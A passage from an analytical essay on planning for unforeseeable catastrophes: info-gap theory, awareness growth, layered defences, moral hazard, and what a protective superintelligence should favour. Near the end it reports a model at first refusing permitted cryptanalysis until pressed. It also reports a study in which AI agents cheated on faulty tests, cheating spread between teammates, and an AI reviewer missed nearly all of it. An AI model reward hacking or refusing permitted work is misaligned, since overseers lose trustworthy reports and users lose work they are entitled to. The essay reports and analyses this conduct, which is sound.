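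The same approach works on the three plans in the loss table. Suppose planners agree only that the chance of the foreseen hazard is between 0 and 20%, and that of the unforeseen one between 0 and 30%. Each pair of probabilities in those ranges is a scenario. Each plan is best in some scenarios, but in others its expected loss exceeds the best plan's, by up to 10.7 for targeted defence, 10.2 for general defence and 4.6 for the mix. The mix falls furthest behind when the foreseen hazard is likely and the unforeseen one is not, so planners could adopt the mix now and move money to targeted defence if evidence of those conditions appeared. The mix remains the most robust choice unless planners raise the upper limit for the unforeseen hazard above about 72%.

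Robust decision making seems the most useful of these methods when planners know the hazards but not their probabilities, as on the Colorado. Its value against unforeseeable hazards is less clear. Lempert and colleagues hope that with enough scenarios, one will be close enough to whatever happens, "surprising or not". That is plausible for a surprise that produces a familiar kind of damage. But people in a meeting suggest the surprises used in the test, so it can include only those that they can imagine and the model can represent.

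### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* starts with a best guess and a limit on acceptable losses. A plan's *robustness* is the largest error in the guess that the plan could withstand without the loss exceeding the limit:

robustness = the largest *h* for which loss ≤ limit at every value within *h* of the guess

The planner chooses the plan with the greatest robustness. Suppose the foreseen hazard has a 5% chance and the best guess for the unforeseen one is 1%. The table shows how high the true chance of the unforeseen hazard could be before each plan's expected loss passed the limit. A plan's robustness is that figure minus the 1% guess.

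| Highest acceptable expected loss | Targeted | Mix | General | Most robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 0.8% | Targeted |
| 10 | 8.9% | 9.3% | 5.9% | Mix |
| 15 | 14.6% | 18.2% | 18.7% | General |

General defence exceeds the limit of 8 even if the guess is right. A planner who insists on good results will therefore prefer targeted defence, while one who accepts mediocre results can have more protection from error. In a review that summarises the theory, Sniedovich describes this trade-off and adds that a plan has no robustness to error if it must do as well as predicted. Targeted defence, for example, has a predicted loss of 3.03, and any rise in the chance of an unforeseen hazard would raise its loss above that figure.

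The theory also measures *opportuneness*, the smallest error that could bring a windfall. With targeted defence, the expected loss would fall to 2.5 if the true chance of an unforeseen hazard were 0.4% instead of 1%. The mix could not reach 2.5, because its expected loss would be 4.8 even if the chance were zero.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that the robustness rule is a simple case of Wald's maximin, because it looks for the worst outcome within a given distance of the guess. This is mainly a dispute about originality, and a rule can be useful without being new. The paper's other main objection is that the search is local. It starts from the guess, moves outwards and stops at the first failure, so whatever lies beyond that point has no effect on the choice.

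Suppose planners choosing a food reserve guess that a disaster would destroy 10% of the harvest, but the true loss could be anything up to 100%. A small reserve that officials release at once covers any loss up to 18%. A much larger reserve covers losses up to 80%, but the law forbids opening it until the loss reaches 20%, so losses between 12% and 20% would cause shortages. The planners' guess can be too low by eight percentage points before the small reserve fails, but by only two before the large one does. Under info-gap theory, the small reserve is therefore the better choice, although the large one would prevent shortages across four times as much of the range of possible losses.

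A local search around a guess is sensible if the guess is probably close to the truth. It is hard to defend for unforeseeable hazards, because nobody has good grounds for a guess. Robust decision making avoids this problem by searching a whole range of possibilities, though planners still have to choose the range.

### A column that nobody can fill in

All of these rules require a loss table that includes the unforeseen hazard and the losses it would cause under each plan, and real planners do not have one. Jebari proposed refuges partly because decision theory based on a fixed model of possible outcomes cannot properly deal with unforeseen events.

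Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition *limited awareness*. It covers possibilities that nobody has thought of yet, such as the greenhouse effect for the first industrialists, and familiar ones that someone forgot to consider. They distinguish two ways awareness can grow. *Expansion* adds a possibility missing from the table, such as a column for an overlooked hazard. *Refinement* splits an existing column, as when officials who had planned for "a pandemic" realise that airborne and waterborne diseases require different defences.

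One remedy is a *catch-all hypothesis*, a final column for "none of the above". Philosophers of science have used one since at least 1970 to allow for theories that nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense if it is meant to cover every other way the world might be. To define "everything else", a planner would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, and nobody has one. They accept a more modest version, which stands for a broad class of possibilities that the planner suspects are missing and might later be able to describe.

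Planners still have to estimate the probability of this column and the losses in it. Experience gives some help. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that policymakers considering a new technology might expect its unforeseen effects to be bad on balance, because those of past technologies have disrupted natural and social systems. The statistician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, developed a simple formula for the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

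chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

If six kinds of disaster appear only once in a record of 40 disasters, the chance that the next disaster will be of a new kind is about 15%. This estimate is better than a guess, but it depends on how finely the record divides disasters into kinds. The record also cannot include human extinction, so it is a poor guide to how large the losses could be.

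Defining the columns by damage instead of cause, as in Avin and colleagues' classification, also makes the catch-all more manageable, because it then needs to cover only unfamiliar kinds of damage. Steele and Stefánsson interpret scenario planning similarly, as an attempt to cover the whole range of possibilities coarsely so that later discoveries only add detail.

### What to believe when the list grows

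Bayesians hold that a rational person's uncertainty takes the form of probabilities, which the person revises in a fixed way as evidence arrives. The usual rule for revising them covers only possibilities that were on the list from the start. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for new ones, called *reverse Bayesianism*. It requires the relative probabilities of the old possibilities to stay the same:

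*P*(A) ÷ *P*(B) = *P*₊(A) ÷ *P*₊(B)

Here *P* is the probability before the discovery and *P*₊ the probability after it, and A and B cannot both happen. Suppose planners see a 6% chance that the worst disaster of the next decade will be a pandemic, a 2% chance that it will be a war, and a 92% chance that there will be no disaster. They then learn of a new hazard and give it a 10% chance. The old figures shrink to 5.4%, 1.8% and 82.8%, and a pandemic is still three times as likely as a war. The rule does not determine how much probability the new hazard should get.

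Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for you. This possibility, which you had not thought of, makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, when scientists realised in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, they had reason to think famine much more likely, relative to no serious harm, in countries far from a nuclear war.

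*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) partly defends reverse Bayesianism by dividing a change in awareness into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility to the list, keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, and then updates on whatever the discovery revealed. On this view, the rule applies only to the first step. Steele and Stefánsson accept the fixed ratios only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones being compared, and conclude that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

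They do defend a rule for people who expect to learn of new possibilities. Under *awareness reflection*, a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, provided that only their awareness will grow. Suppose officials put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 2%, but expect that a thorough search for new hazards would raise their estimate to either 4% or 8%, with equal probability. Their estimate should already be 6%. A similar rule applies to preferences. Officials who favour targeted defence now, but predict that they would favour the mix if they knew more, should switch now.

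Awareness reflection seems sound, and it gives planners a reason to look at their own record. If every past review found more danger than the one before, they should expect the next review to do the same and raise their estimate now. But the principle only requires their estimates to be consistent with one another, so planners who wrongly expect to find nothing new would still satisfy it.

### Does refusing to give a probability still imply one?

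A planner might refuse to assign a probability to an unforeseen hazard. The standard Bayesian reply is that the planner still has to choose a plan, and the choice implies a probability. If the foreseen hazard has a 5% probability, a planner who chooses general defence over the mix is acting as if the chance of an unforeseen hazard were above 17.1%. The Bayesian argues that it is better to state this figure so that other people can challenge it.

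Steele and Stefánsson apply this kind of reasoning to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose a policymaker would prefer to go ahead given any of the listed outcomes, but decides against it overall. A policymaker with consistent preferences must then consider the catch-all bad enough to outweigh everything on the list.

The inference is useful but limited, because a choice depends on the losses an unforeseen hazard would cause as well as on its probability. In the original table, the mix saves 30 units compared with targeted defence if an unforeseen hazard strikes, so someone who prefers the mix is acting as if the chance of one were above 8.3%. If the mix would save 300 units, the same choice implies a chance above only 0.9%, and if it would save 10, a chance above 22%. The planner may also not be minimising expected loss. Someone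 who follows maximin would choose general defence even if the chance of an unforeseen hazard were known to be 1%.

Bayesians often support their view with *Dutch book* arguments, which show that a person whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) argues that these arguments do not apply when unforeseen events are possible. A rational person might refuse to bet for or against something, out of concern about what either bet would lead to if an unforeseen event occurred.

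The paper's own solution is to assume that a decision would turn out in an unforeseen event as it does in similar foreseen ones, which amounts to raising the probabilities of the foreseen events. This works only if defences are similarly effective against both. Before Covid-19, British planners could have raised the probability they assigned to influenza to allow for unknown respiratory viruses. That would have justified more hospital beds, but also more of the influenza antivirals that proved useless against Covid-19.

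Bayesians are therefore right that planners cannot avoid acting on some view of unforeseen events, and giving a range of probabilities for those events is more honest than leaving them out of the decision table. But the Bayesian argument does not show that any one probability in that range is better supported than the others.

### Unawareness and the long run

The problem is most severe for people who want to judge actions by all their consequences, however distant. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most, and they treat "conscious unawareness" as similar to ordinary uncertainty. A person in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future would probably have missed the value of science, but could still have made a rational choice with the information available.

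DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, disagrees. The argument has three premises:

1. To justify choosing one action over another for the good of everyone, people need grounds to expect that its total consequences are better.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds, and the actions are incomparable.
3. Because of unawareness, their understanding of total consequences is that coarse for every pair of actions.

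Concern for the good of everyone, at all times and places, therefore cannot guide any choice. DiGiovanni would represent the value of an action by a range instead of a single number, and rank one action above another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the details. By that standard, even the three plans in the loss table cannot be ranked, because each is best for some of the probabilities.

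DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because ignorance of their direction is no reason to expect an exact balance. Discovering one new effect would also change what people should expect of the others, which would upset the balance. One objection to treating options as incomparable is that it leaves people open to exploitation. A planner with no preference between general and targeted defence might swap the first for the second, then swap back for a slightly worse version of the first. DiGiovanni responds that this assumes the planner must ignore past choices, and that a planner who remembers the first swap can refuse the second.

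*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as a limit on how much a person can compute. The uncertainty that remains may be vast, but it is ordinary uncertainty, which precise probabilities can represent. This makes the problem easier to state, but it provides no evidence about whether the missing considerations would raise or lower the estimate, so a precise estimate could still be little better than a guess.

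The third premise looks weakest when the question is how to protect people from catastrophe. DiGiovanni allows comparisons at a smaller scale if people understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. Food reserves meet this test for ordinary famines, since we can see that a reserve would help people survive a failed harvest without knowing the whole future of the universe. Refuges meet it less well, because nobody has tested one in a global catastrophe. Someone can want people to survive without knowing whether humanity's survival would make the universe better over billions of years.

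People who fully accept the argument might still hope to save resources and keep options open until they understand more. DiGiovanni raises this response but doubts that it avoids the problem, since whoever later controls the stored wealth and knowledge might use them to do harm.

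## How to divide effort between prevention, response and resilience

The plans compared so far differed in which hazards they prepared for. Planners also have to choose when to stop a hazard: before it causes a catastrophe, while the damage is still limited, or after it has spread around the world. These are the three defence layers of prevention, response and resilience, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a simple model for dividing a budget among them. For any one risk over a given period, the chance of extinction is:

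*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose an engineered disease has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The catastrophe would have a 10% chance of becoming global, and a global one would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. The overall chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three factors makes it 1 in 10,000. Cutting the last from 1% to 0.5% therefore does as much good as cutting the first from 20% to 10%, although the second change is 20 times as large in percentage points.

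### Why a large budget should cover all three layers

The next dollar is best spent on the layer where a halving costs least. Each further halving in the same layer usually costs more, because planners start with the easiest measures. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) assume that the benefit of another dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The costs below, in billions of dollars, are invented and roughly follow that pattern.

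| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving | Fourth halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Response | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Resilience layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A government with $3 billion should spend it all on the resilience layer. That would halve the risk twice, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. An even split would pay for only one halving and begin work on the other two layers.

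With $15 billion, the government can afford the five cheapest halvings in the table: three in resilience, one in response and one in prevention. The risk falls to 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 80,000 if all the money goes to resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spending on all three layers only when the total budget is fairly large.

They also advise against spending on a layer that has almost no chance of working. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so *g* is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. The money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

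### How hazards get past each layer

To find out which layers could stop a risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify it by its origin, how its damage scales up, and how it could finally end the species (its "endgame").

| Stage | Class | How the hazard gets past the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | No human activity causes it |
| Origin | Unseen | A small group does not foresee the harm |
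| Origin | Accident | A small group knows the danger but does not intend harm |
| Origin | Malicious | A small group intends widespread harm |
| Origin | Latent | Very many people cause harm without knowing it |
| Origin | Commons | Very many people know about the harm but fail to cooperate |
| Origin | Conflict | Large groups harm each other deliberately |
| Scaling | Large | The damage is already vast when people can first respond |
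| Scaling | Leverage | One or a few steps multiply the damage enormously |
| Scaling | Cascading | The damage grows through many moderate steps |
| Endgame | Ubiquity | The hazard is everywhere that people could live |
| Endgame | Vector | People carry it with them |
| Endgame | Agency | Someone or something deliberately pursues survivors |
| Endgame | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people |
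| Endgame | Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive |

Two nuclear wars can belong to different classes of risk and call for different defences. If a false alarm triggers the war and everyone starves in the darkness that follows, the risk begins as an accident and ends as a habitat risk. Better warning systems and food that grows without sunlight would help. If a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one, and the survivors never rebuild and die in a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided, the risk begins as a conflict and ends as a capability risk. Diplomacy and preserved skills would matter more in that case.

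### Applying the model to an unforeseen hazard

Preventive measures cannot target an unidentified hazard, but general precautions can still lower *c*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that safety norms that prevent accidents also reduce unseen risks, and that people could sometimes replace an accident-prone technology with a safer one. They also suggest making it more blameworthy to create or hide a catastrophic risk, but warn that fear of blame can lead people to conceal dangers.

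Introducing new technology more slowly is another general precaution. A new chemical might, for example, cause sterility ten years after exposure. If it started with a million users and the number doubled every year, about a billion people would have used it by the time the first cases appeared, compared with only four million if the number doubled every five years.

Such precautions can be worthwhile even if each is weak. Three independent measures that each reduce *c* by 20% would together almost halve it, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. But they would do nothing about natural hazards, malicious groups would ignore them, and delays would also hold back technologies that protect people.

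The value of the response layer depends on the time between the first visible harm and a global catastrophe. Sudden hazards leave almost no time, and *g* can also be near 1 for a slow hazard if the harm stays hidden, as with a disease that spreads for months before anyone falls ill. Early detection helps with some of these hazards. A hazard can also disable the response, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing plans for a power cut on computers.

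Refuges could lower *e* for diseases that people carry and for some damage to the environment, but not for hazards that are everywhere or that seek out survivors. The table combines these possibilities.

| | Some people could survive | The hazard is everywhere or hunts survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Damage grows slowly and visibly | Response and the resilience layer can both help, as in most pandemics | Response has to succeed, as with a poison building up in the atmosphere |
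| Damage is sudden or hidden | Only the resilience layer can help, as with an asteroid nobody saw coming | Neither can help, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst or a hostile AI that suddenly becomes very powerful |

In the bottom right cell, *g* and *e* are both close to 1, so the chance of extinction is nearly equal to *c*. General caution is the only cheap defence against a hazard that people would cause, and there is no cheap defence against an unforeseen natural one. Our species' long survival offers some reassurance about natural hazards but none about new technologies, so the case for introducing new technologies cautiously is strongest where a failure would be sudden and leave no refuge.

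### Interactions between layers and between risks

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease, which would lower *g*, but also delay research on a treatment, which would raise *e*. They might also make it harder for terrorists to move around.

One catastrophe can also weaken the defences against another. In 1977, a terrorist attack at one airport caused so many planes to be diverted to another, in Tenerife, that they blocked its usual taxiing route. Aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two airliners collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Similarly, humanity might survive either of two global catastrophes alone but not both in quick succession. Regional wars could also indirectly raise the risk of extinction by making it harder for countries to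 cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to reduce such underlying weaknesses or particular risks.

The model also does not determine how to divide money between different risks, because the rule about halvings applies only within one risk. Planners have to compare the absolute reductions in *p* across risks. Reducing a 1 in 100 chance of extinction by 1% of its size does twice as much good as halving a 1 in 10,000 chance. When a measure works against several risks, the reduction in each counts, which favours general resilience.

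Denkenberger and colleagues compare spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety. Their models give a better than 80% chance that even the last dollar of a $100 million food programme would do more for humanity's long-term future than another dollar of AI safety research. The inputs are too weak to support much confidence in that result. One of the two models relies partly on a survey sent to 32 researchers, about eight of whom replied, including two of the paper's authors. The average estimate of the share of humanity's long-term potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war was 42% in that model and 7% in the other. The figures for AI risk also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

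### Does protection encourage people to take risks?

*Moral hazard* occurs when people take more risks because they have protection. In the three-layer model, a measure that lowers *e* might raise *c*. If a refuge halved the chance that a global catastrophe would kill everyone, but made people careless enough to double the chance of a catastrophe, the overall risk of extinction would stay the same.

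Flood defences provide the best evidence that this happens. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues tested the *levee effect*, the tendency Clark described for people to settle behind new levees, with data on thousands of American levees and about 70 years of land use. They found that after a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the protected land than in the surrounding area. Some of this may be because governments build levees where they expect towns to grow. Regulation seems to have gradually reversed the effect.

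Levees can still be worth building. UC Davis reports that those in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year, but that when levees fail, the long-term damage can be far worse than if there had been no levees. Suppose a levee reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the property behind it grows in value from $100 million to $500 million, and any flood destroys all of it. The average yearly loss falls from $10 million to $5 million, but a single flood does five times as much damage. Protection can therefore reduce average losses while making the worst disaster worse, which is a bad trade if people can't recover from that disaster.

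Evidence from road safety suggests that people offset only part of the protection by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules, such as those requiring seat belts, had encouraged reckless driving and failed to reduce fatal accidents (recounted by the history site Bunk). *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found that drivers took some extra risks, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger.

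### Would food reserves make nuclear war more likely?

A government that expects its people to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one. *Modelling risk responses* treats a state as weighing the expected harm of war against what it could gain. For example, a leader might accept a 1% chance of a war that does 100 units of harm. If shelters and food reserves halve the harm, the same leader would accept a 2% chance, so the expected harm from deliberate risk-taking stays at 1 unit. If there is also a 1% chance of accidental war, which does not depend on this calculation, total expected harm falls from 2 units to 1.5. It would have fallen to 1 if the leader had not accepted more risk. The total chance of war rises from 2% to 3%.

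Leaders may not respond this strongly. *Modelling risk responses* cites two senior American officials of the 1960s, McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, who thought the possibility of a single nuclear weapon hitting the United States was close to an absolute deterrent. If so, reducing the deaths from billions to hundreds of millions would hardly affect a leader's decision. Leaders may respond more to changes in the probability of war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union backed down after the Americans showed that they would respond and that they knew they had more nuclear weapons, though historians disagree about why it backed down.

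Denkenberger and colleagues base their estimate of the moral hazard from resilient foods on the response to scientists' first warnings of nuclear winter. Those warnings raised the expected number of deaths from a nuclear war about tenfold, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said they were one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. They think this reduced the potential damage by only about 10%, because the last warheads added would have hit less populated targets. They conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of a food plan, and use averages of 4% and 0.4% in their two models.

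A simple check gives a similar figure. If a food plan cut deaths by 90% but also reversed the whole 10% reduction in damage, deaths would be about 11% of their original level instead of 10%. This accounts for the size of arsenals but not the chance that leaders would use them. Denkenberger and colleagues think leaders deciding whether to go to war would give little thought to famine in other countries. Even if they are wrong, a plan that cut deaths by 90% would save lives on average unless it made war at least ten times as likely.

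One survey provides some evidence that expecting famine lowers public support for nuclear retaliation. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, asked 3,000 people in Britain and the United States how their governments should respond if Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Half of them first saw graphics about nuclear winter. Support for nuclear retaliation was about 21% among those who had not seen the graphics and 17–18% among those who had. Ingram calls the results statistically significant, but by a standard test on the published counts, the difference is significant only when the two countries are combined. The survey also did not test whether learning about a food plan would raise support again, and leaders may think differently from the public.

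The Cold War is a poor test of whether shelters embolden leaders. Geist (2019) finds in *Armageddon Insurance* that neither American nor Soviet officials considered their civil defence programmes successful, so neither side had much protection to rely on. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that their leaders recognised that nuclear war would be a catastrophe even as they supported preparations to fight one, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

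Who is protected probably matters more than how much protection there is. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that if the Soviet Union alone had effective civil defence, its leaders might believe they could attack and survive, whereas equal protection on both sides would make war less likely. The foundation was campaigning for American shelters, but the distinction between one-sided and equal protection is useful. Food plans that cover neutral countries give an attacker less of an advantage than shelters for its own population do.

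Moral hazard could also arise when the danger is unforeseeable. Nobody can deliberately take a risk they do not know about, but a company might release an untested technology sooner if its managers believed that refuges would preserve humanity whatever went wrong. No one has measured how strong this effect would be. The American experience with floodplains suggests building the protection while keeping strict rules on the activities it might encourage.

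## What a protective superintelligence should favour

Human planners foresee little, have small budgets and often act late. An aligned superintelligence would be less limited in all these ways, so a different mix of defences might suit it. Suppose governments ask such a system to protect humanity from extinction. Baum thought resilience could do little against a hostile AI, but this system would not pose that threat because it reliably pursues what is good for people. It could still be wrong about facts, and other people may build AI systems with worse aims.

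A superintelligence's better foresight should strengthen the case for prediction, its cheaper production the case for general resilience, and its faster reactions the case for response. The main argument for caution is that every defence would depend on the same superintelligence.

### Better foresight, and more to foresee

The argument for prediction runs:

1. A hazard is unforeseeable only relative to a particular defender.
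2. A superintelligence can model mechanisms that no human can.
3. Fewer hazards are therefore unforeseeable to it.
4. It should therefore put more of its effort into anticipatory defences.

In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) expects a global superintelligence to "predict all possible catastrophes far in advance".

Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from cryptography. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it was not a specialist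 in this kind of cryptography. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find until the model found it. Experts had thought breaking the smallest version would take about 2^64 steps, but the model's attack takes about 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the larger versions are still impractical to break. Anthropic benefits from reporting impressive results, but its published code carries out the attack, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reports the weakness. By the grades set out at the start, the weakness was an unknown member of a known class. Cryptographers knew what a successful attack would look like and could test one by running it. Neither would be true of a hazard with a wholly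 unknown mechanism.

Anthropic's researchers also asked the model to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. At first it refused to try, insisting that nothing easy was left to find. After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A superintelligence might judge its own limits better, but its belief that it had found every hazard would still be weak evidence that none remained.

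A bigger problem with the third premise is that it ignores the new hazards that research creates. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless societies greatly strengthen policing and global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

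Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that even aligned AI brings catastrophe closer, because a deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that sped up science might discover "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and easy ways to cause a catastrophe. It could refuse to share them, but others could use similar techniques to build systems that would share them.

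A simple formula shows how much this matters:

unforeseen hazards per decade = new hazards per decade × share that the defender misses

Suppose people miss half of all new hazards and the guardian misses 5%. If research continues at the same pace, the guardian cuts the number of surprises by nine-tenths. If research also becomes ten times faster, the number of surprises stays the same, and if research becomes 20 times faster, the number doubles.

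An aligned guardian could develop protective technologies first and delay dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls *differential technological development*. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the order matters because the same discovery can be ruinous or trivial depending on existing defences. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. But Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The guardian could suppress those only by controlling other people's research as well as its own.

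Intelligence also cannot remove every limit on foresight. Nielsen notes that science depends on facts researchers have to observe, sometimes over long periods. If a chemical causes harm only after ten years, even a superintelligence might need years of data to discover the harm. Other AI systems would be hard to predict too. Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *Humble Superintelligence* that knowing what another superintelligence will do may require carrying out all of its reasoning. If both systems are already using their full capacity, neither can do this in time.

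A protective superintelligence should put much more effort into prediction than people do, because its searches would find more. That is no reason to neglect resilience, since it could still miss as many hazards as surprise us today, and those would probably be the hardest to understand.

### Cheap labour and the cost of spare capacity

If robots could build refuges, food factories and air filters for a fraction of today's cost, the guardian would have less need to choose between resilience and prediction. In the earlier invented example, $15 billion paid for five halvings of the extinction risk, which brought it to 1 in 160,000. All 12 halvings in that table would cost $135 billion. If costs fell to a ninth, $15 billion would pay for all 12 and bring the risk to about 1 in 20 million.

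In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI covers much of the Earth with factories and then kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, similarly argues that if the strongest AI could build so much by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, germicidal lamps and air filters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also recommends protection against biological weapons, including far-UVC lamps and stockpiles of protective equipment.

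But people often neglect defences they can afford, as the Americans did with respirators. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about cybersecurity, where more investment could help defenders, but only if companies make it. Resilience to AI is neglected too, and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that its benefits are spread so widely that nobody has much reason to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. A guardian with its own budget could fill the funding gap, but one that could only advise governments would still depend on voters who reward relief more than preparation.

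Some burdens would not shrink as labour became cheaper. People would still have to spend a year of their lives in Jebari's refuge, for example. Rapid growth could also make a country with spare capacity fall further behind its competitors. Suppose one country keeps 5% of its investment in idle reserves while its rival keeps none, and each country's growth is proportional to the rest of its investment. If the rival grows 3% a year, the cautious country's economy is 3% smaller than its rival's after 20 years. If the rival grows 30% a year, it is 21% smaller.

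The argument from cheap production is therefore strongest for a guardian with no rivals, but the failure of such a guardian would also be the most dangerous.

### How much speed helps

A hazard that takes time to spread gives defenders a chance to stop it, and a superintelligence could decide what to do in seconds. Some hazards may require that speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", in which AI breaks into computer systems in minutes, before human defenders can respond.

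Physical responses involve more than a decision:

response time = detection + decision + production + delivery

Suppose cases of a new disease double every three days. Detection takes 7 days, deciding what to do takes 14, making a vaccine takes 70 and delivering it takes 30. If AI reduces the decision to minutes, the vaccine arrives two weeks earlier. With unchecked growth, there would be about 1/25 as many infections at that point. But the other steps take 107 days, which is far too long for a disease that spreads this fast. AI might also speed up laboratories and factories, but vaccines would still have to reach people.

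Equipment already in place would save much more time. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a general boost to immunity one and a half times, for a combined 18-fold cut. That would end an outbreak in which each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others. These figures are rough guesses, and the effects of overlapping measures don't simply multiply. Even so, a fast guardian would still depend on general resilience, because its quickest response would be to use equipment that works against almost any airborne infection.

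Human oversight also limits how fast the guardian can act. Anthropic's model took a week to discover the improved attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If people had to check the guardian's reasoning this carefully before it closed a port, its speed would be of little use. But false alarms would become dangerous without any checking, and the 27-site sewage network in the earlier example produced about 14 a year. A reasonable compromise is to let the guardian take easily reversible steps at once, such as holding a shipment for two days, and require human approval for anything with lasting effects.

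A fast response cannot help if the damage is sudden or stays hidden until it is everywhere. Bostrom warns that after someone publishes an easy method of mass destruction, there might be only hours or days to stop people from using it. Any system for stopping them would have to exist already.

### A guardian that every defence depends on

If one system makes the forecasts, directs the response and manages the food reserves, a single error could disable all three. Such an error is the shared cause in the beta-factor model, and alignment makes it less likely but does not rule it out. Despite the high hopes quoted above, Turchin thinks people would get only one attempt at a world-governing superintelligence, because a bad one would prevent anyone from building another. Turchin therefore recommends preparing ways to survive a catastrophe as well as ways to prevent it.

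Dividing the work among many copies of the guardian would help only if the copies did not make the same mistakes or pass mistakes to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how AI agents influence one another. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

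When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat had passed also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

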